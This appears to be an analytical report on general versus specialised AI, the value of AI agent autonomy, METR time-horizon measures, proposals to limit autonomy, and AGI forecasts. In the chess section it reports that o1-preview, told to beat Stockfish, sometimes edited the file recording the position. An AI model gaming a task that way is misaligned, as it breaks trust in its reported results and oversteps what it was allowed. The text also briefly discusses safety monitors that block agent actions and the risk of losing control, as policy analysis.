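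In OpenAI's announcement, the words "internal frontier model" link to its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. According to the company's account of that work, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI had noticed a "step change" in an internal model's performance. After hearing rumours that other people had solved two famous problems, it set the model to work on all the open problems of that kind, and its agents had the proof 88 hours later. This indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI already had the model and didn't build it for that problem.

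The clue is weaker than it looks, because a model that is new to a problem may still have seen related work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of OpenAI's coding tool, and he asked the company whether it had trained the model on his sessions. He says OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer his question about training.

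Better evidence comes from models that the public can use. GPT-6 Astra, which also operates office software and plays unfamiliar games, produced ten new mathematical results before the October release. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge said the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and nobody had run the two models under identical conditions. But Astra's own results show that a general model can do original mathematics. The October model is probably general too, since its predecessors were and OpenAI plans to release it, but Marcus is right that the papers alone don't establish this.

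Success in mathematics may not carry over to other work. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's point that reasoning models advance quickly where a computer can verify the answer. Business plans are harder to check than proofs, because a bad one may look fine for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas. The results are evidence of what general models can do, but they provide little evidence of what customers will buy.

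### Finance and medicine

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial, including decades of the company's own documents. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues compared its published scores with those of OpenAI's models. On ConvFinQA, a series of linked questions about the figures in company reports, BloombergGPT had scored 43%, while GPT-4 scored 69%, or 76% when the researchers asked it to reason step by step.

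GPT-4 won partly because it was trained with far more computing power. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 90 times Bloomberg's figure for BloombergGPT. Good financial data could not make up for a gap of that size, though the comparison does not show that such data are useless. In the same study, small models trained for a single task still beat GPT-4 at picking out the names of people and companies in a text.

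A 2025 comparison partly reversed the result. Fin-R1, a financial model with 7 billion parameters, scored 85% on ConvFinQA, while DeepSeek-R1, a general model nearly a hundred times its size, scored 82%. Across five financial tests, the general model still averaged higher, by 78 to 75. But Fin-R1's developers started from a small general model and trained it on about 60,000 worked answers, most of which DeepSeek-R1 had written. Unlike BloombergGPT, which was an attempt to do without a general model, Fin-R1 is closer to a low-cost copy of part of one.

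Medicine followed a similar course. Google adapted a general model to medical questions and called the result Med-PaLM 2. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, then got 90.2% from GPT-4 without any medical retraining. For each question, their software:

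1. found similar questions with known answers;
2. showed GPT-4 those questions, along with reasoning that GPT-4 had written for them earlier;
3. asked the new question several times with the options in a different order;
4. took the most common answer.

Google's next medical model, Med-Gemini, regained the lead in 2024 with 91.1%. Differences this small on an exam matter less than how the systems answer questions from doctors and patients. Vishwanath and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They compared two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1,000 test items included exam questions and realistic conversations that graders marked against doctors' criteria. The general models did better, and GPT-5 did best. The clinical products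 lost points for incomplete answers and for missing the context of a question. However, both products are designed to answer from medical literature that a doctor can check, and this may add little to a benchmark score.

Specialised systems are still cheaper to run. Google's MedGemma, an open medical model from 2025 with 27 billion parameters, came within three points of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA at about a tenth of the running cost. Specialised systems also dominate medical image reading. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI. Most were for radiology, and each had permission for a stated use, such as spotting a possible stroke on a brain scan.

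### Where specialised systems still win

General language models have not come close to replacing the best systems for predicting protein structures or the weather. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and its shape affects what it does. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, partly by comparing the chain with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2's predictions had a median score of 92 out of 100 and were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. A chatbot can explain how folding works, but it is poorly suited to calculating the positions of thousands of atoms.

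Weather forecasting is similar. GraphCast, which Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, divides the world into about a million points and uses 227 measurements at each, such as temperature and wind at various heights. A single moment therefore takes about 235 million numbers to describe, far more than a language model can take in as text. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. Each prediction is then fed back in as the latest observation, and 40 of these steps produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its conventional one.

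General and specialised systems can play each other directly at chess. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament of eight general language models in August 2025, taking the final 4–0. Magnus Carlsen estimated its rating at about 1200, the level of a casual club player. Stockfish, a specialised chess program, is rated above 3500. Palisade Research had earlier told several models to beat Stockfish and given them access to the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that recorded the position. Newer models surely play better, but a general model that reasons in words has no obvious way to match a program that examines millions of positions a second.

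In all these tasks, the data come in a fixed form, such as a chain of amino acids, a grid of temperatures or a chessboard. Success is easy to measure against a laboratory result, the next day's weather or the outcome of the game. People also want the same calculation many times, which spreads the cost of developing a specialised system over many uses, as in the break-even calculations for such systems.

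Specialists have the edge when the input is large and numerical and the task hardly changes. Whether results are easy to check matters less, because a clear measure of success helps developers train any kind of system. Proofs are easy to check, for example, yet general models do very well at mathematics. Mathematical problems differ from each other, a person can state one in a paragraph, and the solution may need an idea from a distant branch of the subject.

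Specialised systems are also getting broader. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins combine with DNA and with possible drugs. Developers trained Microsoft's Aurora on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. Learning several related tasks together seems to help within a field as well as across fields. But neither system can discuss its predictions or do anything outside its own science.

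### When a general model calls a specialist

A general model does not have to outperform a specialised system that it can use as a tool. Suppose a biologist asks an agent whether a mutation could stop a drug from working. The agent looks up the protein, runs AlphaFold on the normal and altered versions, compares the predicted shapes and explains the result. ChemCrow, a system published in 2024, connects GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools. It planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent.

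A general agent's use of a specialised tool is bad evidence that general systems will displace specialised ones, because the tool still does the part that the general model can't. The tool may even be used more. If an agent makes AlphaFold easy to use, people who could never have run it themselves will start asking for predictions, and both kinds of AI will be used more often.

It is better evidence that general systems will make the decisions. The agent decides when to run AlphaFold, on which protein, and whether to believe the answer. A biologist could make the same decisions, so the agent has taken over a person's part of the work, not AlphaFold's. Specialised systems can also depend on general ones, as AlphaProof depended on Gemini to turn a million ordinary problems into material it could learn from.

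### Shares of computing power, spending and use

Test scores show which system performs better, but dominance depends on what people do with the systems. No single source divides all of AI into general and specialised systems, but several figures cover parts of the field.

| Measure | Figure | Which kind leads |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for one training run | About 5 × 10²⁶ operations for the general model Grok 4 (2025); about 10²⁴ for ESM3, a large protein model (2024); about 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2 | General |
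| Spending on generative AI models | $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025, of which $1.1 billion on specialised models | General |
| Private investment in AI companies | $33.9 billion for generative AI in 2024, just over a fifth of the total | Unclear |
| People reached | A third of EU residents aged 16 to 74 used generative AI tools in 2025; 3.5 billion people a day used Meta's apps | Specialised |

The gap is widest in computing power, where the figures are mostly Epoch AI's estimates. Training Grok 4 took nearly 500 times as much computation as training ESM3, and well over 100,000 times as much as training AlphaFold 2. These comparisons cover single training runs, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion to run its models for users, and that most of the rest went on research and experiments. General models probably lead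 on computing power overall, but companies rarely disclose how much their specialised systems use in service, so nobody can say by how much.

The spending figure comes from a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner, in which specialised models make up about 8% of the market. Gartner also predicted that more than half of the generative models businesses use would be specialised by 2027, up from 1% in 2024. Both forecasts could be true, because a company might run ten cheap specialised models and still spend most of its budget on one general model.

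Gartner's figure leaves out most narrow AI, which is not generative and which customers seldom buy separately. Meta, for example, earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024 and relies on specialised models to choose which advertisement each person sees, but none of that appears as spending on AI models. In the investment figure, from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, "generative" includes companies that only make images or music, and the other four-fifths includes driverless cars, data businesses and much else. The split is therefore a poor guide to how much went to general or specialised systems.

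Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that a third of the population used generative AI, which is a lot for a technology that was three years old. Most of the popular generative AI tools are general chatbots. But anyone who scrolls through Facebook or Instagram is using a specialised system that ranks posts, usually without thinking of it as AI. General models lead if use means deliberately turning to an AI system for help, but specialised ones are well ahead if it includes every system that affects what a person sees.

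Specialised systems also make far more decisions without a person involved, for much the same reason as the free chess engine did in the chess club. They choose which posts to show, filter spam and approve card payments billions of times a day. Most of these decisions are trivial, but a bank's fraud detector can leave a traveller abroad with no way to pay for a hotel, and the general model in the bank's app may be unable to reverse the decision.

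## What independence adds, and whether it could be withheld

Companies already let narrow systems such as fraud detectors act without approval. Giving general systems the same freedom could be worth far more. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, tries to estimate how much by simulating an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 under two extreme assumptions. In "Tool World", AI only helps people to work, while in "Agent World" it can replace a person in any job, including research, and can multiply.

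### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

In both worlds, the economy's output depends on its capital (such as machines and buildings), its technology and its labour:

output = capital^0.35 × (technology × labour)^0.65

Labour means human workers in the Tool World, but in the Agent World it also includes AI agents, each doing the work of 1 to 10 people. Suppose a country with 100 million workers adds 100 million agents that each match one person. Its labour doubles, and its output rises by about 57% (a factor of 2^0.65). If its capital also doubles, its output doubles.

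Technology improves when researchers find new ideas, which get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. AI tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, but the number of researchers still depends on the size of the human workforce. In the Agent World, agents also do research by themselves, and each one does as much research as 1 to 20 human researchers.

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys and how many agents each unit can run. Sytsma assumes that between 0.3% and 10% of output is spent on this hardware and that its price falls by 15% a year. More agents produce more output, which pays for more hardware, which runs more agents, a loop that the Tool World lacks. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help to create other agents, so their number can grow faster than the hardware.

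Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different random choice from the ranges.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, the Agent World's economy in 2045 is about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World's, but a few simulations with explosive growth account for much of this difference. The median growth rates, 4.6% and 2% a year, are a better guide to a typical simulation. At those rates, the Agent World's economy would be about 1.65 times as large after 20 years (1.046²⁰ / 1.02²⁰), which is still a large gain. In about 2% of simulations, the Tool World grows faster because the agents are few and inefficient.

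The number of agents that a unit of hardware can run affected the results most. Sytsma calls the range for this number highly speculative, and the top of the range is a thousand times the bottom. The share of output spent on hardware and the agents' skill at research also had large effects.

The gain from agents also depends heavily on their share of researchers. Economies in which agents made up less than a quarter of researchers grew only slightly faster than the Tool World. Where agents made up at least 90%, growth by 2045 was faster by 15 to more than 30 percentage points a year, depending on the passage of the report. If this is right, a country that adopted agents cautiously might get little of the benefit. But this pattern follows from equations fitted to human research, and research by billions of agents might work quite differently.

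The simulations cannot show that independence is better than assistance, because Sytsma assumes most of the answer. The human population limits growth in the Tool World but not in the Agent World, so a large gap between them is unsurprising, as Sytsma acknowledges. Sytsma also assumes that agents are perfect substitutes for people, that companies adopt them without disruption, and that nobody loses control of them, so the Agent World is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

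The two worlds being compared also differ in generality as well as independence. Sytsma describes the tools as narrow and specialised, while an agent that can replace any worker has to be general. A chatbot that gives advice on every subject fits neither world, so some of the gap between them may come from generality rather than independence.

The Tool World may also be too pessimistic about tools, since it assumes that they can never double a researcher's output. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Since the others also had AI help, the gain over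 working alone was presumably larger. The study covers only one task, and progress on it is unusually easy to measure, but it suggests that better AI can greatly speed up research while people still direct it.

### How long a task AI can finish alone

Agents can replace workers only if they can finish whole jobs. METR measures progress towards this with the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

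1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the time for tasks without reliable human results.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The point at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the point at which it crosses 80%.

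The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 40 hours and b is 0.6. The agent then has an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to about four hours. A user who needs reliable work should therefore expect a much shorter horizon than the one in the headlines.

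A horizon of 40 hours measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

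*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. The week is presumably the 50% horizon, which METR usually emphasises. These figures are consistent, since 12 hours in February would grow to about 46 hours by September at that rate.

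The figures for 80% success are less settled. Huxiu gives GPT-6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, but cites no source, and the 12-hour figure matches Opus 4.6 better than Astra. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam (2026) converts scores on Epoch AI's index of general AI capabilities into METR's units, which gives the best model as of 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam then compares such estimates with the companies' own data on the work their staff give to AI.

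| What the figure covers | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks | 50% | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks | Probably 50% | About a working week |
| Best model of 1 September 2026, estimated from Epoch AI's index | 80% | 26.7 hours |
| Real research work at OpenAI | 80% | About 12 minutes, or 16 after an adjustment |
| Real research work at Google | 80% | 9 minutes |

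The gap between 26.7 hours and a few minutes is too large for the choice of model to explain. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software can check. Staff at an AI company ask for things that depend on earlier conversations and half-finished code, and some of their requests may be impossible. The company figures are therefore better evidence of how far people can rely on agents at work, while METR's are better for tracking progress because its test conditions change less.

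An agent with a short 80% horizon can still do useful work on longer tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. On a curve like METR's, with b at 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of two and a half hours would have an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. So OpenAI's two results are roughly what one would expect from the same system.

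The trend in METR's data is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by about as much as people differ, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. The November update contains longer tasks, but METR had to estimate most of the human times for them.

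Equal multiples do not always mean equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The November update also included tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however. Faisal reports that METR rated one model, Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. There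 are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a reliable trend.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. Introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), it gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their finished work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

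In 13 months, AI went from completing one project in 40 to completing two in five. Few measures of independent work have risen so quickly, and the index tests whole projects rather than one convenient part. This is still far from Sytsma's Agent World. A client who gave Fable 5.2 a hundred such projects would get about 59 unacceptable results and would have to check all hundred to find them.

Employers may also expect more than freelance clients do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

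### How much AI research AI leads

In Sytsma's simulations, independence matters most in research, and AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*).

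The figures for how much work AI does alone, 26% at Anthropic and 12% at DeepMind, measure different things. Anthropic's covers all research and development and relies on ratings by its own models, while DeepMind's covers only changes to code. They also treat supervision differently. If an AI planned and wrote a change while an engineer occasionally steered it, the work could count towards both Anthropic's 26% and DeepMind's remaining 88%. The two companies could therefore be using AI in much the same way.

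AI writes well over half of the code at both companies, but neither figure measures that share. An AI can write nearly all of a program while a person decides what the program should do and whether it is good enough. Under the two-ability definition of AGI, who makes those decisions is better evidence of independence than how many lines the AI writes.

OpenAI's figures also vary with the type of work. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. In its September report *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to train or release a model.

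AI can speed up research a great deal before it takes over those decisions. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR staff who studied Anthropic from the inside found that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant acceleration of its own progress.

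METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable relative of Fable 5.2, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. If METR is right about both the acceleration and the limits, Anthropic got much of the benefit of automated researchers while people remained in charge. That is a larger gain from supervised AI than Sytsma's Tool World allows for.

### When checking and errors cancel the gain

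The scores on these tests can help to work out when an agent is worth using. Suppose a professional charges £400 for a job and an agent costs £20. A person checks the agent's work, and the client hires the professional whenever it isn't good enough. If p is the agent's chance of success, the average cost is:

£20 + cost of checking + (1 − p) × £400

The agent saves money only if checking its work costs less than £400p − £20, where p is its success rate. With Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3%, the limit is about £145. If a proper check costs £150, it is cheaper for the client to hire the professional straight away, even though the professional charges £400 and the agent £20.

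The client could save more by not checking at all, but faults would then come to light later, when they do more damage. Let L be the extra cost of discovering a fault late. If a check costs c and catches every fault, dropping it saves money only if:

L < c / (1 − p)

The table applies both formulas to the £400 job. The last column assumes that a check costs £40.

| Agent's chance of success | Most that checking can cost before the agent stops saving money | Largest late cost at which dropping a £40 check saves money |
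|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | The agent never saves money | £41 |
| 21% | £64 | £51 |
| 41.3% | £145 | £68 |
| 90% | £340 | £400 |
| 99% | £376 | £4,000 |
| 99.9% | £380 | £40,000 |

AI has to be much more reliable to justify independence than to justify using it at all. An agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time can be well worth using with a £40 check, but without the check it is worth using only where a fault does almost no harm. If the chess club's agent books a hall for the wrong Saturday, L includes a lost deposit and forty wasted journeys, so the secretary should look at the booking even if the agent is right 99% of the time.

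Checks rarely catch every fault. If a check catches only half, it prevents only half the late costs, so the amounts in the last column double. Poor checking therefore strengthens the case for letting the agent work independently, even though it doesn't make the agent any safer.

An agent can also limit the damage from its errors by asking a question at the right moment. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes 15 seconds without asking anything. The newer one, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. Astra was less independent if independence is measured simply by how long a system runs alone, but users would probably trust it with more work, because answering a short question at the start takes much less time than redoing a website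 built for the wrong industry.

### Powerful tools without full independence

If supervised AI can provide much of the benefit, people might choose not to build fully independent systems. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for this choice in *Keep the Future Human*. He defines AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the combination makes it dangerous. A system with only two of the three, such as a car that can only drive or an expert chatbot that only gives advice, could still be extremely useful.

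Aguirre proposes several limits:

- A legal cap on computing power, at 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it.
- Strict legal liability for harm from systems that are high in all three qualities, so that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
- Lighter rules for systems that are clearly weak in at least one of them.
- International agreements to extend the limits to other countries.

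The cap restricts computing power but not independence. This makes it easier to enforce than a limit on independence would be, because a large training run needs a data centre that inspectors can find, while a small team can write a harness that turns a chatbot into an agent. But a fixed cap gets weaker as efficiency improves. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimates, a developer could do within the cap what took eight times as much computing power two years earlier. The cap is also not far above existing practice, since Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power used for Grok 4 in 2025 was already half the cap.

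In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues propose a tool called "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and would estimate how likely each is to be true. Another would answer questions by taking all the theories into account.

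Suppose there are two theories about a new drug. One has a 70% chance of being right and implies a 10% risk of liver damage. The other has a 30% chance and implies a 60% risk. The system would put the risk at 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60%, or 25%. If it relied on the more likely theory alone, it would answer 10% and make the drug look much safer than the evidence justifies.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a safeguard for agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and software would block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit. This would be cheaper than having a person check every action, which affects the calculations above. The agents would be supervised but still independent, because they could take any action whose estimated risk was below the limit.

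Under the two-ability definition, a Scientist AI would not be an AGI even if its scientific knowledge exceeded any living person's, because it would not act. Keeping it from becoming part of a system that acts might be difficult. A harness could repeatedly prompt it for the action that would best achieve some goal and then carry out that action, which would make the Scientist AI the model inside an agent. Bengio's design may prevent a system from developing its own goals, but people could still supply them.

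Withholding independence would also slow research that depends on experiments. A Scientist AI could propose the next test of a metal bar, but someone else would have to run it. A laboratory that let an agent run its tests overnight would finish sooner.

### Competition, and Anthropic's delay

The usual objection to both proposals is that competition will make them fail, and Aguirre takes it seriously. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he predicts that people will hand control to AI "because they cannot afford not to". His example is a chief executive whose rivals use AGI to make faster and better decisions. The executive follows the AI's advice because it keeps working, and eventually does little more than approve it.

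The incentive is easiest to see with two companies that can each sell either tools or agents. The invented figures below show one company's profits in millions of pounds.

| | Rival sells tools | Rival sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| Company sells tools | 10 | 4 |
| Company sells agents | 15 | 8 |

Each company earns more by selling agents, whatever its rival does. Both therefore sell agents and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had sold only tools. If one company promised to sell only tools, it would earn less, and its rival's agents would still be on the market.

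Aguirre's liability rule would change the figures. If the expected legal cost of selling agents were 6, profits from agents would fall to 9 and 2, and tools would be the better choice in both columns. But the rule has to cover both companies. If the rival is in a country that doesn't enforce it, the rival still earns 15 from agents while the company that obeys the law earns 4.

The table assumes that customers prefer agents. Where errors are expensive, agents are not yet reliable enough for customers to prefer them, and a company that sells well-supervised AI may win customers from one that doesn't. The pressure to sell agents should grow as they improve. In the earlier calculation, raising reliability from 90% to 99.9% increased the late cost a client could tolerate from £400 to £40,000.

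Anthropic tested the competition argument in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

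A leading company held back, at least briefly, while its rivals carried on. This is evidence against the strongest form of the argument, which is that "no participant can stop unilaterally". The Keep The Future Human chapter attributes this belief to participants in a race.

The likely effect of the delay supports a weaker form of the argument. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. A small effect is plausible when other companies keep training their models and Anthropic keeps doing research. If every leading developer had waited six weeks, the postponement would presumably have been much longer, which is a reason to put limits in laws and agreements that bind all of them.

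The delay is less informative about whether companies would choose tools over agents, because Anthropic postponed a model without making it less independent. The 14-day wait is closer to that choice because it withholds permission to do one important kind of work. But Aguirre wants to keep the limits until people can show that stronger systems are safe, rather than for a fixed period.

Sytsma's estimates suggest why a short delay is much easier to accept than a permanent limit. In the median simulation, each month sooner that agents begin to multiply is worth about 5% of annual output, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. A delay of two or three days would cost roughly $90 billion to $140 billion, and a delay of six weeks about $1.9 trillion. To give up the Agent World until 2045, a country would need other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of output, depending on how averse it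 is to risk. The lower figure equals the cost of a two-year delay. These estimates assume that the agents are safe, so they leave out the main intended benefit of a delay, which is greater safety.

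## When AGI might mature and become dominant

The harm from delaying AGI depends on when it would otherwise arrive, and forecasts of that date differ by decades. Many forecasts treat three dates as one. Arrival is when a system first meets a definition of AGI. Readiness is when such systems are reliable and cheap enough for ordinary use. Dominance is when they lead other kinds of AI on a stated measure, such as spending or decisions.

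The chess club's agent might arrive in the year it first runs a tournament, keeps the accounts and settles a quarrel without help. It might not mature until years later, when it rarely books the hall for the wrong day and costs less than the secretary's time. Even then, it might not be dominant, because members might still use the chess engine and the chatbot far more.

Under the two-ability definition, AGI has already arrived for work done at a computer. Forecasters usually use stricter definitions, and they rarely forecast dominance.

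### The main forecasts

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with 2,778 participants who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", with instructions to consider feasibility, not adoption. The 1,714 answers, combined, gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

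The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a newer survey, from April and May 2026. It covered AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that:

- outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, compared with how people performed in 2025;
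- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that chance included, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 50% chance by about 2057. The cost limit brings this definition closer to practical readiness, but few employers would pay five times a person's wage unless they badly needed the speed.

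Other forecasters expect AGI sooner. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists a February 2026 forecast from the prediction website Metaculus, which pooled the predictions of about 2,000 people and gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. It also lists an estimate of about 28% by 2030 from Samotsvety, a small group with a strong forecasting record. These figures are second-hand and approximate. The scorecard also gives the researchers' median in the 2023 survey as 2040, but the published figure is 2047.

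In January 2023, Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that could pass an "adversarial" Turing test, in which the judges try hard to identify the machine. The human competitor would be in the top 5% of people and could consult experts. This test is far harder than a five-minute casual conversation, but a system could pass it without ever acting on its own. If the group has kept that definition, its forecast is more about language and knowledge than independence. The Metaculus question that Samotsvety adapted also tests some physical work, because the system has to assemble a model car.

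The AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive during 2027. This is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI would beat top human experts at virtually every task and be able to automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

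| Forecast | Sample | What has to happen | Date of 50% chance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | At least 264 experts and superforecasters | A commercial system beats nine in ten professionals at most non-physical work | 2050 for experts, if it happens | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
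| Metaculus, February 2026 | About 2,000 forecasters | One system passes a hard Turing test and several other tests | 2033 | 25% by 2029 |
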